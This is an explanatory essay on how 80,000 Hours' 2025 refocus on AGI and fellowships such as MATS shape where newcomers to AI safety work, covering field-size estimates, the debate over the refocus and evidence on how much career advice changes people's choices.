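# How career advice and training programs amplify changes of direction in AI safety

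## How people enter AI safety, and what it means for the field to change direction

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work that aims to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is young and few universities teach it, so most newcomers enter through a handful of nonprofit channels. They read an article or hear a podcast, take an introductory course, talk to a career adviser or search a specialist job board, and apply for a fellowship. A fellowship is a funded program, usually several months long, in which they do research under a mentor. Then they look for a job. People in the field call this sequence the pipeline.

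Few organizations run the pipeline, so a change of mind at one of them can affect many careers. 80,000 Hours, the field's best-known source of career advice, made artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) its main focus in 2025. In December of that year, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) described a "strategic pivot" by their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and toward problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. A field pivot is a similar change on a larger scale, in which a large part of the field comes to treat different problems or lines of research as the most important. Whether one team's change of direction starts a field pivot depends partly on whom the field trains next, and in what.

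### 80,000 Hours, MATS and the other programs

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit founded in Oxford in 2011 that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. It publishes career guides and a podcast, runs a job board and offers one-to-one advising calls. Its website, which includes *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, lists nine AI-focused career paths, among them technical research, governance, hardware and grantmaking. These come before eight other paths, such as journalism and pandemic prevention. Loss of control over AI comes first in its list of the world's core problems.

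MATS, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, is the largest of the technical fellowships. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to MATS (2026). The summer 2026 cohort had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, based in Berkeley and London. Each fellow joins a "stream", which has its own research agenda and one or more mentors who lead it. The mentor pool therefore determines the range of work a fellow can do. This pool consists of the researchers a program accepts as mentors for one cohort and the number of places each receives. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort receive $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a monthly computing budget of $8,000, as MATS (2026) announced when it moved to three cohorts a year.

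*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several similar programs, including LASR Labs in London (13 weeks), ERA in Cambridge (10 weeks), Astra in Berkeley (five months) and a fellows program at the AI company Anthropic. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs the best-known policy equivalent, in London and Washington. Part-time remote programs such as SPAR take people at an earlier stage.

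### One newcomer's route

Marta, an invented newcomer, is 27 and writes payments software in Porto. She hears a podcast episode about AI risk on the way to work and reads the articles it links to. The episode and articles give her a reason to care and a rough ranking of problems. Nobody has turned her down yet, but she has already passed through a filter, since the material reaches people who listen to long English-language podcasts and can imagine changing jobs because of an argument.

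She then takes a short online course from BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches the basics of AI safety, which gives her the vocabulary and an overview of the field. An advising call helps her see where her skills might fit, as does a conference where she asks a dozen strangers what they would do in her place. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) describes a real round of such conversations in Oxford. The gist of the advice was "Do things. Ideally with other people", so as to form views and revise them quickly. Much of the talk about which kinds of research are rising and which are finished probably spreads through informal advice like this, which is hard to trace.

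The job board shows Marta what employers want this month, and much of it is research experience she lacks. Fellowships are meant to provide that experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring and training, calls them the default way for researchers to enter the field. Marta spends five weeks at ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches engineers the machine learning they will need, and then applies to MATS.

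The MATS application is long. One applicant spent 22 hours on it and did not receive an offer (yeedrag, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). The time went to four parts: 4 hours on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and automated scoring then cut the pool to 804 people, who could apply to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

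On MATS's track for empirical research, research skill makes up half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplies that half by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is adjacent to the work of the streams and by 0.60 if it is distant, so a strong researcher from a distant area can lose up to a fifth of the maximum total score. This is a sensible way to find people who will be productive in twelve weeks, but it also favors people whose experience already fits the research agendas on offer.

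Suppose Marta gets in and is assigned a mentor who tests models for dangerous abilities. She had no firm preference among agendas when she applied, but her first paper, her first reference and most of her professional acquaintances now come from her mentor's agenda. When she looks for a permanent job, employers will want evidence that she can work independently, and all of hers will be in that agenda. Zurek cites interviews with hiring managers who select heavily for independence because they lack experienced staff to supervise juniors.

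Many people enter by other routes. An established machine learning researcher can apply directly for jobs. Fellowships select for research ability, so people with general management or operations skills have few programs open to them. Zurek thinks their most promising way in is through personal connections.

### The main research agendas

A research agenda is a shared line of work with its own questions and methods. Five kinds of work come up again and again in arguments about where newcomers should go:

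- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, with the aim of explaining or predicting its behavior.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and of what it tends to do, especially where the behavior could be dangerous.
- Oversight and control cover two neighboring problems: checking the work of AI systems that people cannot easily judge, and limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.
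- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on basic questions, such as what it is for a system to have goals and when people can justifiably trust one.
- Governance is work on the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how AI is built and used.

These groups differ greatly in size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) assigns each technical organization to a single category and estimates its staff. Its entries add up to about 120 people at organizations labeled interpretability, about 100 at those labeled evaluations, and eight at active organizations labeled agent foundations. The labels are crude (all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff count as interpretability), but the contrast is too large to be an artifact of labeling. Five fellows taking permanent jobs would enlarge the agent foundations group by more than half, but the evaluations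 group by only about 5%.

### How big the field is, and how many people the programs train

McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At least some programs could have accepted more people but chose not to.

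The programs are set to train about twice as many people in one year as the whole field employed in 2025. At McAleese's growth rates (21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest), the workforce would reach nearly 1,400 by late 2026, a net gain of fewer than 300 jobs. If the count were complete, there would be at least seven fellows for every new job.

McAleese's count is incomplete. It covers people at organizations that work openly on AI safety, and an academic reader pointed out that this leaves out many university researchers who do the same work under another name. The figures for the large AI companies also look low. McAleese's tables list 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and have no entry for xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at the four companies, though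 Olson's definition of safety work may be looser. Some other figures are too high. A member of one Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks.

The number of fellows overstates the number of new people, because some do more than one program. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine of the more advanced fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. The true overlap is probably higher, because the data came from LinkedIn, where people tend to leave out less prestigious programs.

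Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, and MATS gives the same figure for its own alumni. That rate seems unlikely to hold for the 2026 intake, because even 1,600 remaining fellows would outnumber everyone McAleese counted in 2025. Either the field is several times larger than that count, or most of the new fellows will not find permanent places in it. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and calls the result directional, and Zurek suspects that a smaller share of alumni from short and remote programs stay in the field. The 80% is best read as describing the established programs when they were smaller.

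Recent arrivals also make up a large share of the workforce. Projecting McAleese's growth rates backwards gives about 570 people in 2022, which suggests that part of the jump from 400 to 1,100 came from more complete counting. Even using the 570 figure, close to half of the people in the field in 2025 had arrived within the previous three years, and the share would be more than half if many of the earlier ones had left.

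### Amplification and lock-in

Amplification happens when a change of view among a few advisers or selectors produces a larger change in what newcomers do. Suppose advisers used to think 20% of newcomers should go into evaluations, and now think 30% should. If the actual share rises from 20% to 40%, the pipeline has doubled the change. A rise to only 25% would mean the pipeline had halved it.

Career advice and training can amplify a change of direction even if nobody involved holds an extreme opinion. Imagine two agendas of equal merit and three steps, advice, mentor selection and hiring, each of which favors the first agenda by 1.2 to 1. Together they favor it by about 1.73 to 1 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), so 63% of the people who complete all three steps work on the first agenda, compared with about 55% if only one step favored it. Steps that favor different agendas offset each other. The overall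 effect therefore depends heavily on whether advisers, mentors and employers form their opinions separately or take them from one another.

Lock-in is an allocation of people that persists after the reasons for it have weakened, for instance because a method worked less well than expected, or because timelines (estimates of when AGI or something similarly transformative will arrive) became too short for slow research to produce useful results in time. If half of a cohort is still doing interpretability five years later, that is not lock-in if they are doing it because it is still useful.

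People often complain that the pipeline locks in whatever was popular when it selected its cohorts. This complaint combines three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. One claim is that the programs change what newcomers do, compared with what they would have done otherwise. A high retention rate cannot establish this, because a program that picks 126 determined people out of 2,203 will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

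The complaint also assumes that the programs move people in the same direction. But mentors can disagree about what is worth doing, so the programs might instead scatter people across different kinds of work. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes each fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu" and gathers the projects of four programs to see how they are distributed. If they vary widely, the programs would do little to amplify a change of direction.

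Finally, the movement has to be hard to reverse. If the field grows so fast that a few cohorts can make up half the workforce, a few cohorts weighted toward one direction can shift the whole field. A few later cohorts could shift it back just as quickly, unless people from the earlier cohorts have by then become the mentors who choose new entrants.

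## What 80,000 Hours changed in 2025 and since

On March 20, 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people steer the world safely through the arrival of AGI. It posted the announcement on the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement devoted to working out how to do the most good, which 80,000 Hours considers itself part of. Risks from AI had topped the organization's list of world problems since 2016. The announcement kept that ranking but changed how much of the organization's work would follow from it.

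Staff gave three reasons for the shift, and the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on 80,000 Hours' website still includes them, with one revision. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms about AI had not yet settled, so people who got involved early could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

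Only the first reason involves a date, and readers immediately challenged it. The announcement cited a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about when AGI would arrive. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that a system could meet the question's criteria by passing a few tests and assembling a complicated model car, while still being far from able to replace any office worker. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the announcement cited it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. The forecast was about 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. Internally, staff used a definition from Google DeepMind, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

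80,000 Hours stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and told readers to expect no new articles on such topics for the foreseeable future. It also cut back its work on building the effective altruism community. It kept old articles and podcast episodes online but promoted them less, and its job board still listed other kinds of jobs but held them to a higher bar. It judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, so projects that weren't about AI could still qualify. Research on engineered pandemics could, for example, because AI may make them easier to cause. 80,000 Hours described the change as a bet that might not pay off, and said some people trying to do the most good should still work on other problems.

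### What happened to each channel

Two weeks after the announcement, Bowerman posted a plan for each of the organization's programs. The effects varied widely because some programs had concentrated on AI for years and had little left to change, while others had been covering topics ranging from malaria to insect welfare.

The podcast changed most. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that only about 12 of the 38 main episodes released in 2024 had focused on AI, which did not match the urgency the team felt. Bowerman put the share over the previous two years at about 40%, and 80,000 Hours planned to raise it to about 80%. At 38 episodes a year, that would cut the number of episodes on other topics from 26 to about eight. Rodriguez was sad to lose many of those episodes but supported the decision. The team then grew, partly to make up for years in which its founding host had also run it.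 By August 2026 it had four hosts and had been renamed the studio team, according to a hiring notice coordinated by Lucia De Santis.

The website's writers switched almost entirely to AI because their time was limited. An article about nuclear policy takes weeks that could go to an article about AI, whereas an extra job listing takes almost no time. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had added a section on AI, including an article on the case for expecting AGI by 2030. It had also published profiles of three more problems: people using AI to seize power, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without any single takeover.

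The site continued to cover subjects other than AI. In September 2026 its main menu had a separate tab for AI careers, but factory farming, global health and climate change were still among the seven "core problems" listed by 80,000 Hours. Bowerman had decided to keep sending new visitors to the general career guide first, perhaps with AI appearing earlier in it. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, described a new edition of that guide for bookshops, which kept its general subject and added two chapters on AI.

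80,000 Hours decided in mid-2024 to start a video program, which had no older material to replace. The program's head, Chana Messinger, began work in early 2025. The first long film on its new channel, AI in Context, was about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. The program's stated goal is now to make documentary-style films about AI risk.

Advising changed less than one might expect, because advisers had for several years chosen applicants partly for their interest in the organization's top problems, AI above all. They would still talk to someone who wanted to work on animal welfare, but the bar rose for all applicants, partly because the team was short of staff, and the number of calls fell by about 20%. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that advisers had also begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. This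 outreach may matter more than the higher bar, because it lets advisers choose whom to persuade instead of waiting for applications from people already persuaded by the organization's articles.

The job board kept listing jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but staff relied more on automated tools and outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which assesses charities, to select them. Bowerman acknowledged that coverage might get worse in fields with no good evaluator. Staff spent the time this saved on AI jobs and tested ways to make the most important ones stand out. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, interpreted "relevant to AGI" broadly enough to include jobs in biosecurity, in nuclear security and at effective altruism organizations.

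However, focusing on AI does not determine which AI jobs do good. When 80,000 Hours launched its video channel, a commenter asked why its job board still listed dozens of positions at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some outside safety.

Shorter timelines were changing 80,000 Hours well before 2025, as its headhunting service shows. The organization paused the service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates, in January 2021, when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023. By then staff knew of more candidates and jobs, particularly in AI, and they thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favored programs that produce results quickly. In April 2025 the team introduced an automated version that cut the human work on a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes.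 By the end of the year it had partly reversed that change and was focusing on searches run by people with AI assistance, because it judged that a few excellent searches for the best organizations were worth more than many good ones.

In the podcast, at least, a modest change of view produced a large change in output. The staff already ranked AI first, but they became more convinced that it was urgent, and the planned share of episodes about AI doubled. This is an early form of amplification, which happens inside one organization before any newcomer hears an episode.

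### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

In its original forum announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible. The version on its website said the same until January 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed the wording to AGI "within the next decade" without changing its strategy. In a note explaining the change, it says it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks 2030 to 2035 more likely, with neither period having more than a 50% chance.

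Someone who gave a 20% chance to AGI by 2030 and a 30% chance to the following five years could have accepted both versions, because "plausible" is a weak word. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 80,000 Hours quietly dropped its premise and kept the conclusion.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours published a fuller statement of its strategy, which depended even less on a particular date. It said that AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work would likely exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, it cautioned that this was not its current forecast, since staff had chosen a conservative date so that the document would age well. The rest of the case concerns the size of the risk, the few thousand people working on it, and the chance to influence laws and institutions while they are still forming. The organization calls itself "cause-neutral", meaning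 it would change its activities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

This is probably not lock-in, which requires the reasons for a choice to have weakened. Only one of the three has, because AGI is now expected a few years later. AI was already the top-ranked problem in 2016, when most of the staff expected AGI much later, so the choice of problem can hardly have depended on AGI arriving by 2030.

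The expected date of AGI did contribute to the decision to drop nearly everything else. How much it contributed depends on how long people take to become useful. In an invented example, a message about AI alone produces 10 people who start useful safety work after one year. A broad message about doing good produces 14, but they take five years because they come in through other causes and change their minds slowly. If AGI is five years away, the narrow message yields 40 person-years of work before it arrives and the broad one yields none. At ten years the narrow message still leads, by 90 to 70, and the broad one catches up only at 15 years.

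On those figures, someone who moved their forecast from five years to ten should become less sure of the narrow strategy but still keep it. The figures leave out the broad message's value to other causes, which would bring the crossing point closer, and the possibility that AI progress stalls. Still, they show why keeping the same strategy after changing a forecast is poor evidence of lock-in.

Better evidence would come from finding a forecast change large enough to matter and checking whether the organization responded, but that will be hard to do from outside. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach and promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong. An anonymous reader asked whether it would publish those signs, and how likely it thought it was that the decision was a mistake. Nobody in the thread answered either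 question or another reader's proposal for a public commitment to reverse course. The May 2026 statement contains a condition for changing course, but no date or measurement that would show when the condition had been met.

Hiring could also raise the threshold without anyone intending it. One supporter of the refocus expected it to help recruit people who cared a lot about AI and knew the subject well. That helps a team that makes AI podcasts, but it also means that a growing share of the people who would have to recognize a mistake will have joined because they agreed with the decision. The staff had reached 50 by early 2026, and Koehler, who runs the website team, wrote that May that the organization wanted to grow significantly that year.

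80,000 Hours' advice has changed much more than its strategy. In the March 2025 thread, the commenter Geoffrey Miller argued that there was no safe way to build AGI and that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop efforts to build it. Arden Koehler replied that research on how a pause might work was within scope, but was pessimistic about getting the world to stop developing such a commercially exciting technology and thought trying would be a bad strategy.

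Twenty months later, Rob Wiblin, the podcast's longest-serving host, used the organization's newsletter to ask the general public for help in slowing AI down (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin 2026). He addressed people who cannot switch to working on AI full time and offered them seven projects, beginning with talking candidly to friends and family, posting their views on social media and contacting their elected representatives.

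The appeal is based on the argument that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat it as a top priority. If they did, Wiblin thinks, the US government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, made in a handful of factories and housed at known locations. In his view, a treaty with China to pace development would then be easier to reach.

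Wiblin presents this as a personal view, and pacing development is less drastic than the shutdown Miller wanted. But a route that a senior colleague had considered unpromising in 2025 now appeared in the newsletter as something to start this week. This didn't require a new strategy, because "help AI go well" is broad enough to cover both joining a lab's safety team and lobbying to slow the labs down. The message reaching newcomers can therefore change a lot while the official focus stays the same.

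### The argument over the refocus

In the most upvoted reply to the announcement, a commenter called Rockwell was persuaded that the new direction was valuable but still wanted the old organization to exist. Rockwell thought it would be very hard to replace a career advice organization that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement, a high search ranking and the community's trust. Rockwell would have preferred a sister organization for AI under another name, and other commenters asked about similar arrangements.

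Staff had considered it. Cody Fenwick replied that they really had to decide what to do with the people and website they already had, and that the website did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Koehler mentioned a possible second site ("10,000 Hours?") but leaned toward changing the existing one, since a new site would need years to build an audience. Koehler also argued that, for 80,000 Hours, being impartial between causes meant following the evidence to the most pressing ones and telling readers the result, rather than giving every cause a hearing.

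Neel Nanda, whose Google DeepMind team would later change its own direction that December, thought the new arrangement was an improvement. He thought that if the advisers had strong views about where their advice should lead, it was better to be open about them than to try to appear neutral. A commenter named Jason objected that advisers can choose how far to steer people, and that most therapists keep their opinions out of the room without being dishonest. On Jason's scale, which runs from client-centered counseling to recruiting for a cause, 80,000 Hours had never been at the counseling end and had just moved further from it.

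Another reader, Jakob Lohmar, had argued that effective altruism needs at least one career organization covering all causes, and that 80,000 Hours should remain one because it was the best candidate. Jason showed that the same argument worked just as well with "AI risk" in place of "all causes". Both kinds of organization are worth having, so the choice seems to depend, as Jason pointed out, on which gap someone else could fill sooner and which would do more harm if it stayed open for one to three years.

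Other organizations were candidates to fill the gap in general career advice. Probably Good gives advice across causes and was restarting its one-to-one calls, and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal welfare. But the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, thought it was the wrong organization to run such a service, at least for now. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said that it lacked the staff and would face hard trade-offs.

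Soon after the change, Noah Birnbaum, an organizer at the University of Chicago, wrote that the group there would probably stop sending students from its introductory course to 80,000 Hours for advice. The group had been presenting the calls as suitable for every kind of career, which no longer seemed honest. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested giving students a list of several advising services. Groups could also keep recommending 80,000 Hours' own material, with a warning about what it might leave out. This advice is sensible, but if groups follow it, students already interested in AI will go to 80,000 Hours and the undecided will go elsewhere, so its advisers will meet fewer people whose minds are still open.

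Other complaints were about how 80,000 Hours made and announced the decision. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, did not expect a public vote, but found it strange that one organization's staff should decide, based on their own beliefs, something likely to reshape a whole movement. Jason would have liked more warning. Nick Laing thought the announcement was cheerful in tone and passed over the most obvious costs. Bowerman apologized for the hurt it had caused, and Koehler, who had reviewed the text, regretted not having done more to show that the staff had weighed the costs. Messinger found it reassuring that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. That addresses the complaint about haste better than the complaint that no one was consulted. The program-by-program plan that other organizations needed came only after the announcement.

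One commenter, who posts as JWS, wanted the 80,000 Hours podcast to interview more skeptics. JWS worried that a show with more episodes on AGI and few guests who doubted its importance would look to outsiders like a group confirming its own opinions. The suggested guests included the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet.

The staff conceded most on the last big objection, that fewer people would come to AI through other causes. Håkon Harnes pointed out that many people start with global health or animal welfare and move to AI later. Romain Barbe, for example, found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did some good, and would have skipped a site about AI. Barbe later translated the 80,000 Hours career guide into French, and in 2024 gave more to AI than to any other cause.

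Messinger called the loss "definitely a hit", though one worth taking. Koehler thought the audience might well shrink, but hoped to gain older people and others who respond to urgency, and pointed out that AI now seems less abstract to newcomers than it once did. Bowerman replied more bluntly that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. For someone like Barbe, much now depends on the general career guide. As long as new visitors see it first, a person with no interest in AI can still come in as before, although AI may come up sooner than it used to.

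## How far career advice moves people, and how its message gets exaggerated

The refocus changed what 80,000 Hours produces, but its effect on the field depends on how much the organization changes the career decisions of the people it reaches. Discussions of this often confuse four quantities. Reach is how many people see the advice. Reported influence is how many of them say it affected them. Placements are cases in which someone took a job or fellowship they had found through one of the services. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the advice. Amplification depends on the counterfactual effect, which is much harder to measure than the other three.

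### Reach

80,000 Hours says that by early 2026 its website had reached more than 10 million readers and its advisers had spoken to more than 7,500 people. In 2024 the site had 6.6 million visits and 157,000 hours of reading, an average of less than a minute and a half per visit, so most visits must have been short. The podcast had only about 99,000 subscribers, but they spent 375,000 hours on it.

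An advice organization's audience can grow a lot without many careers changing. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled to about 560,000 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. In 2025 an internal analysis suggested that the ads were not attracting promising users as cheaply as staff wanted. The organization cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

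Advising reaches fewer people but takes up much more of their attention. Advisers hold about 1,400 calls a year (1,317 in 2024, from 9,444 applications), more than the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field. If one call in 20 brought in someone who would otherwise have stayed out, advising would add about 65 people a year to AI safety, a field that gains fewer than 300 jobs a year. At one call in 200, it would add six or seven. The number of calls is probably accurate, but it isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

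Following up with advisees would not show how far the advice moved them either. Advisers favor applicants who are already interested in AI, so many advisees would probably have gone into AI safety anyway.

### What people report

The most quoted figure comes from the 2024 EA Survey, a large questionnaire for the effective altruism community. 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents said the organization was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, a higher share than for any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections.

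*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from anyone who identified with effective altruism or engaged with it "however loosely". People who read a few 80,000 Hours articles and lost interest had little reason to respond, so the 59% overstates the organization's influence on readers in general. 80,000 Hours also sent people to the survey, and excluding them lowers the share to 53%, which is still the highest. Respondents could select several influences, so a person who credited 80,000 Hours may also have credited a friend and a student group. The 59% also measures influence on getting involved in effective altruism, which is different from taking a job in AI safety.

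In a survey that 80,000 Hours ran among its own users in 2022, an even more flattering 61% called it the most influential resource for their careers. Staff had recruited respondents through the newsletter, the podcast and their list of past advisees, and had also written to people who appeared in an internal chat channel for success stories. Very little can be inferred about the average reader from that sample. The survey is more useful for describing the most engaged users, 59% of whom already placed AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems, three years before the refocus.

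More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it. That total could be too low or too high, since some people change course without reporting it and others credit 80,000 Hours with changes they would have made anyway.

### Placements

For its update on late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Some placements from the board are fellowships such as MATS, so the board also sends people to the next step of the pipeline. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of top candidates. Employers also received more weak applications through the board than in 2024.

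More than 181 people probably found work through the board, because employers don't always know where an applicant saw a vacancy. In its previous review, 80,000 Hours guessed that its placement totals could be too low by a factor of up to three. But the board's counterfactual effect is probably smaller than 181 placements, because many of those people could have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, and if they hadn't applied, the employer would usually have hired someone else.

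The 80,000 Hours headhunting team applies a stricter test. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. That total will miss some later hires. In 15 cases in 2025, staff had fairly good evidence that the search mattered, because the employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it had not been considering. 80,000 Hours concluded that these jobs would probably have gone unfilled otherwise, but the evidence shows only that these candidates would not have got them. The employers might have found other people.

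The service has grown since. De Santis said it had placed more than 40 people since 2025 and run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the latest quarter. Still, about half of the people hired for the jobs it tries to fill were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates.

### The correction of 2019

80,000 Hours once tried to estimate its counterfactual effect directly by looking for people who had changed their plans because of its advice and rating each change by its likely value. By the time of its review of 2018, it had tracked more than 130 changes rated 10 and was shifting its focus to changes rated 100 (80,000 Hours, 2019). These usually involved more senior jobs, and staff thought they had about ten times the counterfactual impact.

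Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, the foundation that provides most of 80,000 Hours' money, then contacted some of the people behind the best cases. She asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the organization's effect on the career changes it tracked was half as large as the 2018 evaluation had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list that staff maintained until early 2023, calls this the most important mistake they discovered in 2019.

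Five changes that had been rated 100 or more failed the new standard. On the old scale, those five together counted for at least as much as 50 changes rated 10. A total that depends so heavily on a few cases can be badly wrong even if staff judge most other cases correctly.

The people in those cases may not have exaggerated. Many already had ties to effective altruism, where friends, events and other organizations also push people toward new careers. Someone who read 80,000 Hours and then changed jobs can truthfully say that it helped, even if a friend would have given them the same advice a month later. The evaluation also mishandled cases where advice only made a change happen sooner. Someone who enters AI safety two years early loses the skills and contacts they would have gained elsewhere in that time, and staff had not properly subtracted that loss.

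The factor of two is one analyst's estimate, based on some of the top cases, and 80,000 Hours was unsure how far to revise its figures. The estimate applies to the career changes in the 2018 evaluation, so we can't simply use it to halve the 59% or the 181. Staff also thought their new system missed a substantial part of their impact.

Todd (2021), then the chief executive, reported in *80,000 Hours Annual Review* that under the new rules staff had tracked only 11 new "top plan changes" in 2020, after removing one old case, and 188 lesser ones. Staff thought their work in 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer changes than their work in 2017, despite a larger budget. Their best guess was that fast audience growth between 2015 and 2017 had let them reach many people who were ready to change careers, and that this could happen only once. If so, doubling the audience today might produce far fewer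 than twice as many career changes.

### A randomized trial of similar advice

Giving advice to a randomly chosen half of applicants is a better way to find out what it does. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two such trials by Animal Advocacy Careers. In one, the organization invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour call in the style of 80,000 Hours. In the other, it gave 161 of 321 applicants a place on a nine-week online course. All applicants got a questionnaire six months later.

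The people offered calls or the course did somewhat better on most measures. But more of the control group had dropped out, so the two groups were no longer comparable. The research group Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. Even with no dropouts, a trial with 67 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could easily have missed a small but worthwhile effect.

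Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' LinkedIn profiles between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied, which avoids the problem of unanswered questionnaires. The results looked promising, but staff had to judge each profile subjectively, and few people complete a career change within a year.

Neither service seemed to change participants' attitudes. This is weak evidence from a different cause, but it fits the expectation that people who apply for advice have mostly decided what they care about and want help acting on it. Advisers may therefore do more to help people move faster in their chosen direction than to change it.

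### Earning to give

Most people who hear a message from 80,000 Hours never speak to an adviser, and many hear it second-hand. The message that reaches them can differ a lot from what staff meant. The earliest well-known example is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

80,000 Hours used to tell the story of a man who went to work for a trading firm and gave away $40,000 in his first three months. Journalists loved the idea of earning to give. Staff had always thought that only a minority of people should do it. But at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014, they found that many attendees, supposedly the people who knew the organization best, saw it mainly as the group that advocated earning to give. Staff later concluded that they could have done a lot more to prevent the misunderstanding.

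Staff tried to correct the impression that earning to give was the standard advice, but the correction went much further than they intended. By 2019, according to *The career and the community*, an essay first posted on the effective altruism forum, earning to give had become "uncool", even though no leading figure had openly disparaged it. People had come to see it first as the standard advice and then as slightly embarrassing, while staff had only ever considered it a good option for some people.

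Corrections tend to overshoot partly because committed readers hear them much more often than casual readers do. Someone who reads every post may hear ten times that earning to give is not for everyone, while someone who read a single newspaper article in 2013 may never hear it. If an organization keeps repeating the correction until it reaches the casual reader, committed readers will have heard it so often that it sounds like earning to give is a bad idea.

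Advice about how many people should do something is also hard to pass on accurately. "Fewer people should do this than you think" makes sense only to someone who knows what the listener thought before. A friend who repeats it will probably shorten it to "don't do this". In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a collection of interviews about the organization's flaws, one critic similarly thought staff wrote as if everybody would read all their posts, including corrections, when people take away little more than the headline.

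### Talent gaps

To get people thinking about jobs as well as donations, 80,000 Hours and others began to say that effective altruism had "talent gaps". They meant that organizations could not find people with particular skills. Many readers, especially recent graduates, took this to mean that organizations were short of capable people in general and would be glad to hire them. They applied, got rejected, and in some cases became disillusioned with the whole movement.

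80,000 Hours admitted that the phrase had caused confusion and proposed talking about specific "skill bottlenecks" instead. *The career and the community* predicted that readers would misunderstand this too, by working on their skills and neglecting credentials, contacts and reputation, which often matter just as much.

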